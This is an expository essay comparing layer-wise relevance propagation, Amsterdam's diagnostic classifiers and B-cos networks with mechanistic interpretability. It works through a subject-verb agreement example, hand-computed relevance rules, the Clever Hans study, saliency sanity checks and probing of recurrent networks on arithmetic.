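# Three European explainability traditions and their distance from mechanistic interpretability

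## The four research programmes and what each tries to explain

A neural network is a program whose details nobody writes by hand. Engineers choose its overall structure, fill it with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and let an automatic procedure tune those numbers on examples until the outputs are right. The finished network may recognise a cat or continue a paragraph very well, but its numbers do not show a human reader why it gave one answer and not another, which is what interpretability research tries to explain.

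Three lines of that research developed in continental Europe. The oldest came from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and TU Berlin, where Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP takes the score behind a network's decision and distributes it, layer by layer, among the inputs. The second line began at the University of Amsterdam in 2016. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small classifiers, called diagnostic classifiers or probes, to read a chosen property from a network's internal state. The youngest line comes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle,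 Fritz and Schiele (2022) rebuilt the network from units that respond strongly only when input and weights point the same way, so that the network's own computation supplies the explanation.

Mechanistic interpretability, the fourth programme, tries to break a trained network into parts whose functions a person can state. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The programme took shape around 2020, when Olah and his collaborators were studying image models, and is centred at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and in the San Francisco Bay Area and London groups that work closely with them. People still dispute what "mechanistic" covers.

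The three European lines had different founders, data and aims. The Berlin group worked on photographs and handwritten digits, and wanted a human expert to be able to check a classification using a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to it. The Amsterdam group started with nested arithmetic expressions, and used its classifiers to test rival hypotheses about how a network handles hierarchical structure. The Saarbrücken group also worked on images, but thought researchers should improve the network rather than the explanation method.

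Amsterdam was one of several groups that developed probing. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the idea to two separate 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word representations. Several groups, including the one in Amsterdam, gave the method a more settled form between 2016 and 2018, while Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for vision models.

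### One sentence and one model

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model will rate "are" above "is". The verb has to agree with "keys", but the singular noun "cabinet" comes between them. Both people and language models make mistakes on sentences of this kind, as *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) points out. That paper suggests that models may rely on narrower patterns or surface shortcuts rather than a general rule of agreement. The example is useful here because researchers from very different traditions have studied it. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* to illustrate their work on pythia-1b, a small, openly available language model.

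The model first turns each word into a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in pythia-1b. These lists then pass through 16 layers of the same design, each transforming the previous layer's output. Weights are settings fixed during training, and they stay the same for every text. Activations are the values the model computes as it processes a particular text, so they differ between "keys" and "key".

Each layer of pythia-1b has eight attention heads and a block of 8,192 neurons. The neurons work on one word position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. This sentence requires attention heads because the model predicts the verb at the position of "cabinet", but the evidence for a plural subject is three words earlier. The residual stream runs through all the layers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the transformer, the standard design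 of current language models, as a set of parallel streams, one for each word position. Heads and neurons read from the stream and add their results to it, so the state at each position builds up by successive additions.

At the last position, the model converts the final state of the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so it measures how strongly the model favours the plural. In pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.48 in favour of the correct verb over 192 pairs of test sentences, which makes the correct form roughly 32 times as likely as the wrong one.

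The last term is the gradient, the rate at which one quantity changes as another does. Here it measures how much the gap between "are" and "is" would change if a single activation rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust weights, and many explanation methods use the same calculation to score words or neurons.

### Four questions about the verb

Someone using LRP would ask which words mattered. The method starts from the output score and passes it backwards, dividing it by fixed rules, until every word has a number. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, describe the result as one value per input, counting for or against the decision, with the values in each layer adding up to the score. To use invented figures, if the score for "are" is 5, LRP might give +4.5 to "keys", −1 to "cabinet" and +1.5 to the other three words together.

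Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), a Munich group, ran a similar test in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They trained four networks to predict a verb's number from the words before it in Wikipedia sentences. When the networks predicted correctly, LRP gave its highest score to the subject in 86 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the network. This is a good result, but less striking given that picking the word right before the verb finds the subject in about two thirds of those sentences. That method fails on the cabinet sentence. The test also assumes that a network that gets the verb right must have used the subject. Poerner and colleagues admit exceptions such as "few if any events in history are", where "few" is a reasonable clue to the plural.

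Researchers use diagnostic classifiers to test whether the model stores the plural, and where. They run many sentences through the model, save the activations, label each one singular or plural, train a small classifier on them and test it on new sentences. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues in Amsterdam did this with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word and carries a memory forward. The classifiers recovered grammatical number more accurately from the upper layer's memory than from the lower layer's. Accuracy for the upper layer was 91 per cent when the model went on to choose the right verb and 65 per cent when it chose the wrong one. For the lower layer, the figures were 76 and 58 per cent.

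B-cos researchers try to build models whose explanations are exact. For any input *x*, a B-cos network's whole computation can be written as a single table of multipliers, **W**(*x*), and the output equals **W**(*x*) times *x* exactly. Multiplying gives each word's contribution, and the contributions add up to the output. Applying this method to pythia-1b would require changing the model and retraining it. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) extended the design from images to text by converting BERT and two related models. Their experiments cover the classification of news topics, film reviews and hate speech, but not next-word prediction.

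Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the circuit that computes subject-verb agreement, meaning the subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out the behaviour. Yao and colleagues, who work in Austin and Zurich rather than at one of the large laboratories, found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons become strongly active at the subject's position if the noun is plural. The head, in layer 13, carries this signal to the final position, where the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb. Some of these eight promote the correct form, though others, oddly, work against it.

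These answers can all be true at once. "Keys" can be the decisive word, its grammatical number can be decoded from the upper layers, and a particular head can carry that information forward. The disagreements are about the evidence each method offers.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Correlational evidence comes from observing a network without disturbing it. A probe's accuracy, for example, shows that certain activations correlate with plural subjects. Causal evidence comes from changing something inside the network and seeing whether the output changes. The distinction matters because a network can hold information that plays no part in its answer. Belinkov cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which a probe learned to predict a property that was useless for the task the network was trained on. Even a network with random weights contains much that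 a probe can use.

Giulianelli and colleagues also tested whether the LSTM uses the features their classifiers had found. They paused the model just after the subject, adjusted its activations to move the classifier's prediction closer to the correct answer, and let the model continue. Its accuracy on a standard agreement test rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent, and they concluded that it does use those features. This conclusion does not hold for probes in general. Elazar and colleagues, whose work Belinkov discusses alongside the Amsterdam paper, removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's representations and found that removing an easily probed property sometimes did little damage to the model's predictions.

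*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found that the number of the subject became easier to decode after layer 7 of a transformer, yet switching off the candidate circuits never hurt subject-verb agreement much. One possible reason is redundancy. If several parts of a network do the same job, removing one may change little, so a failed intervention is weak evidence too.

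Circuit researchers rely mainly on interventions, typically activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) patches one attention head at a time. It saves the head's output while the model processes a clean sentence, inserts that output while the model processes a version with a different subject, and measures how much of the original preference comes back.

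Yao and colleagues tested their whole circuit in two ways. They first replaced its activations with averages over many sentences, which removes any information the activations carried about the particular subject. The gap fell from 3.48 to 0.76, so the odds for the correct verb dropped from about 32 to 1 to about 2 to 1. They call the size of this drop, 78 per cent of the original gap, the circuit's necessity. Then they ran one sentence of a pair with the circuit's activations taken from the other, as if "key" had become "keys". The gap swung to −2.29, so the model favoured the wrong verb by nearly 10 to 1, although the text had not changed. They score this as a sufficiency of 83 per cent, where 100 per cent would match the effect of actually swapping the noun.

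That is strong evidence about one route through one model. It is not the complete mechanism, and Yao and colleagues do not claim it is. A second attention head also carries some of the signal, they chose part of the circuit by hand, and the circuit fails on sentences with an added adverb. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) used patching on a different model, Gemma 2B, and found the same general outline. Grammatical number passes from the subject to the last position through an attention layer, with further processing after it.

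LRP and B-cos explanations fit neither description neatly. Both use the network's actual weights and activations, so they are more than a correlation observed from outside, but neither involves an experiment on the network. Yao and colleagues used a related gradient-based score to shortlist neurons and then intervened on those neurons to test the shortlist, which seems the right way to use such a score.

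### Explaining a finished network or building another

A post-hoc explanation is made after training and takes the network as given. LRP is post-hoc, since Bach and colleagues designed it for classifiers that are already trained. Diagnostic classifiers are also post-hoc, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc too. Only the B-cos group offers a built-in explanation, which the network's design provides for from the start. Böhle and colleagues also work backwards through the layers to extract the explanation, but they train the network to be explainable in exactly that way.

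The preference for built-in explanations comes from a worry about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network actually computes. A faithful explanation may not look sensible to a person. Poerner and colleagues give the example of the surname "Kolstad", which appears 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in a group about electronics. A human annotator asked to mark the words that show a post to be about electronics ignores the name. A network can use it to predict the topic, and a faithful explanation of a network that does so must include it.

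Scores that add up exactly to the prediction do not guarantee a faithful explanation either. Bach and colleagues showed this themselves with a sharing rule that meets this condition but gives every input the same sign as the prediction. Under that rule, "cabinet" would count as evidence for "are".

Wang and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods often miss the true decision process. To measure this, they deleted the words that an explanation ranked highest and recorded how far the model's confidence fell, averaging over different amounts of deletion. On news topics, confidence fell 64 points for the B-cos explanation of a B-cos model and 52 points for the best post-hoc method on an ordinary BERT. Part of that difference may come from the models rather than the explanations, since the best post-hoc method reached 58 points on the B-cos model itself. Conversion also lowered accuracy on film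 reviews by about four points. The explanations are exact only for the converted network, so an exact account of why a B-cos version of pythia-1b chose "are" would not establish why the original chose the same word.

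## Layer-wise relevance propagation in Berlin, 2015 to 2019

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of conditions. Each neuron receives its score, called relevance, from the neurons it feeds into and passes all of it to the neurons that feed it. This keeps the total the same in every layer, a property known as conservation. Bach and colleagues pointed out that many ways of distributing relevance satisfy these conditions, so anyone who uses LRP also has to choose a rule for doing so.

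### The rules, worked by hand

The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If neuron *i* has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to neuron *j*, it contributes aᵢwᵢⱼ. With zⱼ for the sum of all contributions to *j*, the relevance of *i* is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

An example network has two inputs, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2, and two hidden neurons. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

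- h₁ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(2a₁ − 0.5a₂) = 1
- output = h₁ + 2h₂ = 5

The output is 5, of which h₁ contributed 3 and h₂ contributed 2, so those are their relevances. Inputs a₁ and a₂ contributed 1 and 2 to h₁'s value of 3, so they receive relevances of 1 and 2 from it. Their contributions to h₂ were +2 and −1, which sum to 1, so they receive 2/1 and −1/1 of its relevance of 2, which are 4 and −2. In total, a₁ has a relevance of 5 and a₂ has 0.

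Multiplying the gradient by the inputs gives the same answer more quickly. Both hidden neurons are active, so the ReLUs change nothing and the output is (a₁ + a₂) + 2(2a₁ − 0.5a₂), which equals 5a₁ + 0a₂. The gradient is 5 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, and multiplying it by the inputs gives 5 and 0 again. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, note that the two methods agree for any network built from ReLUs and max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest of several values. The methods agree because, under the basic rule, the ratio of a neuron's relevance to its activation passes down through the weights exactly as a gradient does. For these networks, the basic rule therefore adds nothing to a calculation that every deep learning library already performs, so anything distinctive about LRP must come from its other rules.

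The basic rule also produces extreme relevance values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives +2 and −1.99, the sum is 0.01, and the two inputs get 200 times and −199 times the neuron's relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator, which prevents this but loses some relevance during propagation. Another solution in the 2015 paper, the alpha-beta rule, distributes relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, with adjustable weights for the two groups. At one extreme, it ignores negative contributions.

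The gamma rule, a later compromise, replaces each weight w with w + γ × max(0, w), so positive weights count for more and negative ones stay the same. Setting γ to 0 gives the basic rule, and a very large γ gives the positive-only one. With γ = 1 on the lower layer of the example, the contributions to h₂ become 4 and −1, so a₁ gets 4/3 of 2 and a₂ gets −1/3 of 2. The shares from h₁ do not change, because both of its weights double.

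| Rule on the lower layer | a₁ | a₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Positive contributions only | 3 | 2 | 5 |

An ε of 1 is absurdly large for such a small network, and I have chosen it only to make the leak visible.

 

Three of the four rules conserve relevance, so we cannot use conservation to choose between them. Deleting inputs does not settle the question either, because the result depends on the order of deletion. If we set a₂ to zero first, the output stays at exactly 5, because h₁ loses 2 while h₂ gains 1 and counts double. Setting a₁ to zero as well then removes all 5 units, which matches the basic rule. If we delete a₁ first, the output falls by 3 and a₂ accounts for the remaining 2, which matches the positive-only rule. Both answers are defensible, but a₂ gets no relevance in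 the first and 2 units in the second. The matches are this exact only because the network is tiny.

In practice, researchers use different rules at different layers, and Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) recommend which to use where in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. For VGG-16, a standard image network, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, used a special rule for the pixels, the gamma rule with γ shrinking from 1 to 0.01 across the convolution layers, and the basic rule in the final layers. An LRP heatmap therefore depends on the choice of rules and settings, and a reader needs to know what they were.

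### Deep Taylor decomposition

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) conceded that the choice among propagation rules had been mainly heuristic, and tried to derive the rules from a first-order Taylor expansion. This approximates a function near some point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved. For a classifier that detects buildings, the expansion is taken around a root point, which is a similar image with a building score of zero, such as the same photograph with the building blurred out. The relevance of each pixel is then the slope at the root point times the difference between the two images at that pixel.

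Finding a good root point for a whole network takes a lot of computation and may be impossible. Montavon and colleagues therefore ran a separate, much simpler expansion at every neuron and chained the results. The resulting rules were similar to the earlier ones with particular parameter settings.

The contributions assigned to the inputs of neuron h₂ still depend on the root point. The neuron's value is 2a₁ − 0.5a₂, with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2. If the root point is (0, 0), the contributions are +2 and −1, as in the basic rule. If it is (0.5, 2), where only a₁ has changed, all the relevance goes to a₁, as in the positive-only rule. So deep Taylor decomposition explains where the rules come from, but it replaces the choice of a rule with the choice of a root point.

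Montavon and colleagues narrowed the choice by requiring heatmaps to conserve relevance and contain no negative values. The second requirement assumes that nothing in the image counts against the decision. That may be reasonable for a building detector, but not for the sentence about the keys and the cabinet, where "cabinet" may make the model more likely to predict "is". Montavon and colleagues also acknowledged that the two requirements are not enough, since a heatmap that assigns the entire score to the first pixel satisfies both.

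### The Clever Hans study

In its best-known application, LRP was used to show that a classifier relied on the wrong cue. This kind of error is called a Clever Hans effect, after a horse. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans seemed to understand human language because he read his questioners' facial expressions, and that he failed when he could not see them.

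Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). (Sebastian Lapuschkin had published the original LRP paper as Sebastian Bach.) They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small image patches. Both were very accurate on categories such as horses, trains and cars.

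On some horse photographs, the deep network's heatmap placed relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's placed it mostly on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag (a line of text crediting the photograph). About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it was distinctive of horses.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse images greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The heatmap had suggested where to look, but these edits are much better evidence because they established that the tag affected the classifier's decision.

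A person cannot inspect thousands of heatmaps, so the group also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort them. SpRAy computes an LRP heatmap for every image in a category, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, and groups them by similarity using spectral clustering. This method also computes a sequence of numbers called eigenvalues, and large gaps in the sequence suggest how many distinct clusters there are. A person then looks at the clusters and works out what each one means.

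SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one, relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the remaining two, it lay on a source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. This split suggests that SpRAy responds largely to where relevance falls in the frame, so it should find a tag in a fixed corner more easily than a misleading texture that turns up anywhere.

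SpRAy also revealed a problem in the deep network, which had seemed reliable until then. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures at the edges. On aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The group had missed this when they checked heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. Bach and colleagues had made a similar observation in 2015, when they noticed that blue sky seemed to help an earlier classifier recognise aeroplanes.

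Another case involved a network that played the Atari game Pinball. It scored extremely well, but its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they saw it move the ball next to a high-scoring switch and then nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. On a real pinball machine, this nudging would have triggered the tilt mechanism.

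### Testing heatmaps by removing pixels

Most pictures have no tag to cut out, so the Berlin group needed a general test. Their test removes pixels in order from highest to lowest relevance and tracks how steeply the model's output falls. A steeper fall means a better heatmap. Wang and colleagues later ran a similar test on B-cos models, deleting words instead of pixels.

The meaning of "removing" depends on the data. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so inverting a pixel is enough. For colour photographs, Samek, Binder and colleagues disturbed whole regions in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), and compared three heatmap methods on three large image collections. Montavon and colleagues cite that work as quantitative evidence that LRP's rules support the classification decision better. Fisher vector classifiers work on overlapping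 patches and barely respond to one altered pixel, so *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) replaced the descriptions of patches instead of the pixels.

The test has weaknesses. It uses only the order of the pixels, not the size of their scores. All four rules in the table above rank a₁ over a₂, so they would get identical marks despite disagreeing about a₂. Which method wins can also depend on how much of the image is removed. In experiments on two image networks, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank or neutral input to the real one, produced by far the fastest fall at first, but the fall then stalled.

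A more basic worry is that the score may fall merely because a photograph with holes in it resembles nothing in the training data. Researchers try to limit this by filling the holes with plausible content or a blurred copy of the original. But blurring hardly changes a clear sky and does a lot of damage to an outline, so a heatmap that traces the outlines of objects would probably do well whether or not the network relied on those outlines.

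### Criticism from inside and outside the group

Berlin researchers co-wrote some of the sharpest criticism of LRP. *Learning how to explain neural networks*, a joint paper from TU Berlin and Google Brain, argued that LRP gives the wrong explanation even for a linear model, the simplest neural network. Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote both this paper and the original LRP paper.

Kindermans and colleagues base their argument on data with two inputs. The first is the quantity of interest plus some interference, and the second is the interference alone. The best model subtracts the second from the first. If the quantity is 1 and the interference is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and the model correctly outputs 1. The basic rule assigns 4 to the first input and −3 to the second. Kindermans and colleagues say it should assign 1 and 0, because the second input contains no information about the quantity.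 Their remedy, PatternAttribution, is a form of deep Taylor decomposition that learns from data which part of each input carries the signal.

A defender of LRP can fairly reply that the model does use the second input, because changing it from 3 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 4. The basic rule describes how the model computed its answer, while PatternAttribution describes where in the data the evidence was. People looking at a heatmap usually want to know both, and often assume that one heatmap shows both.

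A second joint paper, *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), is harder to answer in this way. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then made a copy for pixel values between −1 and 0, and adjusted the first layer's biases (the constants it adds) to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same weights and produced the same outputs and gradients for every digit, but their LRP heatmaps were different.

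The small example shows why. Subtracting 1 from both inputs makes them 0 and 1, and adding biases of 2 to h₁ and 1.5 to h₂ keeps the hidden neurons at 3 and 1 and the output at 5. But the basic rule now assigns all 5 units of relevance to the biases and none to the inputs. LRP uses zero as the neutral input, and after the shift, zero corresponds to an original value of 1. Kindermans and colleagues also added a pattern of checkered boxes to the inputs and cancelled it in the same way, which made the boxes appear in the heatmap of a digit. PatternAttribution passed both tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent taxonomy of such methods, treats problems of this type as a failure to specify a baseline. This seems right, and it implies that authors should report the baseline along with the rule.

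### Randomised weights

Julius Adebayo, who also co-wrote that paper, led a more influential critique, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A heatmap that is supposed to explain what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively through the network, and compares the heatmaps before and after. Another compares heatmaps from a normally trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

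*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) singles out guided backpropagation among the popular methods that did badly. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values on the backward pass, and its crisp pictures barely depended on the weights. That result does not automatically apply to LRP, but later tests found that several LRP variants also change relatively little when the weights change.

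Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf offered a mathematical explanation in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). It concerns methods that modify the backward pass so that all or most of the shares are positive. Under the positive-only rule in the small example, h₁ sends a third of its relevance to a₁ and the rest to a₂, while h₂ sends everything to a₁. If ten layers in a row have these same shares, 61 per cent of the relevance ends up at a₁ when it all starts at the first neuron of the top layer, and 59 per cent when it all starts at the second. The starting point has almost no effect on the result, even though it is what distinguishes an explanation of "cat" from an explanation of "dog".

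Sixt and his co-authors measured this in real networks by sending different relevance patterns backwards and checking how closely their directions converged. They found convergence in deep Taylor decomposition, in LRP with modified rules, and even in PatternAttribution. Methods that use the plain gradient avoid it, and so does the basic rule, because it is equivalent to gradient times input. But the basic rule is noisy. Repeating the ten-layer calculation with its shares gives a₁ 42 times the starting relevance in one case and −123 times in the other. The gamma rule lies between these extremes, so a larger γ gives a cleaner picture that probably depends less on the upper layers. Researchers in Berlin and elsewhere had already noticed that some heatmaps looked the same for different classes and had proposed adjustments, but they had not explained the cause in this way.

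### The Berlin reply

Binder and colleagues answered the randomisation test in a paper released in 2022 and published in 2023. Five of its six authors had co-written the 2015 paper, so they were defending their own method, but their arguments can be checked independently.

They began with two tests that gave conflicting rankings of explanation methods. In the first, they replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each picture with blurred patches, using three image networks and averaging the results across 1,000 photographs. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test reversed this ranking.

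This is partly because of how the randomisation test compares heatmaps. It often uses the structural similarity index, which depends on how much two images vary together, and treats low similarity as a sign that the heatmap has changed. Two maps of pure noise do not vary together, and Binder and colleagues proved that such uncorrelated noise scores about as well as possible on this measure. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient methods have an unfair advantage.

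They also argue that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should keep the grass blank. Strong activations also tend to remain influential after randomisation. If one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the formula in their paper gives at most about a 3 per cent chance that random weights will make the less active group's total contribution larger. ResNet-34 also has skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. Its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals after the researchers randomised a single layer, so its heatmap should not have changed completely.

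Later work also weakens the original verdict. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed the randomisation test on these tasks, so the outcome depends on the task as well as the method.

In their reply, Binder and colleagues argue successfully against using the randomisation test to rank methods, and they limit their claim to that. They accept that an explanation should change when the weights do, and would keep the test as a yes-or-no check. But when they randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, wiping out what the upper part of the network had learned, the heatmaps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish. They give good reasons for this, but someone who has only the heatmap could easily take it as evidence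 of a sensible decision when the network was no longer making one.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reading these heatmaps as pictures of the input information a network uses, rather than as scores for each pixel. This reading fits the VGG-16 result fairly well, but it gives up LRP's distinctive claim that every number is a definite share of the output. Circuit researchers working on transformers later checked LRP more directly by comparing its scores for a network's internal components with the measured effects of patching them.

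## Diagnostic classifiers in Amsterdam, 2016 to 2022

The Amsterdam work grew out of linguistics and cognitive science. In her doctoral dissertation, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, Dieuwke Hupkes (2020) recalls that in 2015 she planned to build a sentence parser that a brain could plausibly implement, and first wanted to understand how existing models worked. Sentences have parts nested inside other parts, and researchers have long argued over whether a neural network can handle this. The question is easier to study with arithmetic than with English, because researchers can specify exactly what a network should have stored halfway through a calculation, but not halfway through a sentence.

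### Two ways to work out a sum

Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, trained recurrent networks on a small artificial language. Its words are the whole numbers from −10 to 10, the plus and minus signs, and the two brackets. The meaning of an expression is its value, so (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) means −1. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time, and its only memory of earlier symbols is a list of numbers called the hidden state. The most successful networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which learn how much of the old state to keep at each step. Their hidden state had only 15 numbers.

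The group trained each network on 3,000 random expressions of each of five lengths, the longest containing seven numbers, and tested it on expressions with up to nine. In the fuller study by Hupkes and colleagues, most of the 20 GRUs generalized to lengths absent from their training data, and their errors grew slowly as the expressions got longer.

A program that reads from left to right can reach the answer in at least two ways. The recursive strategy solves each bracket separately and stores the outer results until the bracket closes. The cumulative strategy, called "incremental" in the 2016 paper, keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It stores no earlier results but must track the signs in front of the open brackets. In the example, it adds the 3 because the minus outside the brackets and the minus inside them cancel.

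| Symbol just read | Recursive: value in current brackets | Recursive: set aside | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | nothing | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 7 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 5 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| Last brackets | 5 − 6 = −1 | nothing | −1 |

Both strategies end at −1, so the network's answers don't show which one it follows. But after the 3, its hidden state should contain −1 if it follows the recursive strategy and 6 if it follows the cumulative one.

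Hupkes and colleagues first tried to answer the question by inspecting individual cells. Two of the 15 changed sharply whenever the cumulative strategy would switch between adding and subtracting. This looked promising, but the output layer barely used one of them. Inspecting cells individually also misses anything the network spreads over several cells.

A diagnostic classifier avoids guesswork and can use more than one cell at a time. The group worked out the value each strategy should have at every symbol, froze the GRU, and trained a linear model to predict those values from the hidden state. The linear model only takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's 15 numbers, so it has little capacity to do the arithmetic itself. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predicted and expected values had a correlation of 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one.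 Another classifier, which predicted whether the running total was in adding or subtracting mode, was almost perfect for expressions with up to five numbers and 93 per cent accurate for those with nine.

The two strategies give the same value after every number when all the brackets open at the start, as in (((5 − 3) − 2) − 1). Some overlap is therefore inevitable, and the 0.52 does not mean that the network half follows the recursive strategy.

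The cumulative strategy fitted badly when expressions nested the other way, as in (5 − (3 − (2 − 1))). Veldhoen and colleagues thought this made sense, because such expressions leave more signs to remember. Two years later, Hupkes and colleagues read the same pattern as a mismatch. All the brackets in these expressions close at the end, so a program following the cumulative strategy never needs to look up a remembered sign. The later reading seems right, since it follows from the procedure as they wrote it. The GRU also made much larger errors on these expressions. It may have relied partly on ignoring the brackets and applying each sign as written, a shortcut that works only when the brackets open at the start.

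The values the classifiers read out also drifted with every symbol, whereas a strict running total changes only when a new number arrives. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network approximates the cumulative strategy but integrates information more gradually.

The arithmetic classifiers tested a hypothesis about the network's algorithm, whereas most later probing studies looked for a property, such as whether a word is a noun. Veldhoen and colleagues described their aim as finding the algorithm, citing David Marr's work on vision, and circuit researchers later pursued much the same aim. A diagnostic classifier only partly achieves this aim, since it can show that the hidden state contains a running total, but not which connections compute the total.

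### Where agreement goes wrong

In 2018 the group moved to English, and Giulianelli and colleagues presented their study of subject-verb agreement at BlackboxNLP, a workshop in Brussels on analysing neural networks for language. They took an LSTM that other researchers had trained, with two layers of 650 units, and examined how it carried the grammatical number of a subject to a verb several words later. An attractor is a noun between the two that has the opposite number, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are".

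The classifiers decoded the number best at the subject and the verb, and less well in between. Yet the model often produced the correct verb form, so it must have kept the information somehow. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that it stored the number in a different form between the subject and the verb. To check, they used a technique from neuroscience, training a separate classifier for each word position and testing it at all the others. Their test sentences had the attractor three words after the subject and the verb six words after the subject.

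Classifiers trained at the subject or the verb did poorly at other positions, but those trained at any of the five positions in between worked about equally well at the other four. The LSTM seems to use at least two codes for grammatical number, a short-lived one around the subject and a more stable one that lasts until the verb. A single classifier trained on all positions together would have obscured this difference.

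The same tests showed where the errors arose. In sentences where the model chose the wrong verb, the classifier's accuracy was already lower at the subject and the following word, before any attractor had appeared. The attractor lowered accuracy only slightly in sentences the model handled correctly, but in the others accuracy fell below chance at the next two positions. Giulianelli and colleagues took this to mean that the states no longer contained any information about the subject's number. But if the below-chance accuracy is not just noise from a small test set, it suggests that the states now encoded the attractor's number.

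The problem began at the subject, so the researchers adjusted the activations there, using the gradient of the classifiers' error to move them towards the correct label. The shift lasted through the rest of the sentence and grew stronger in places. It also altered the LSTM's gates, which the researchers had not adjusted.

The model had originally scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests" as the next word after "An official estimate issued in 2003". The intervention lowered the score for "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44. The scores for "suggests" and the other words barely changed, so the intervention did not work by generally disrupting the model.

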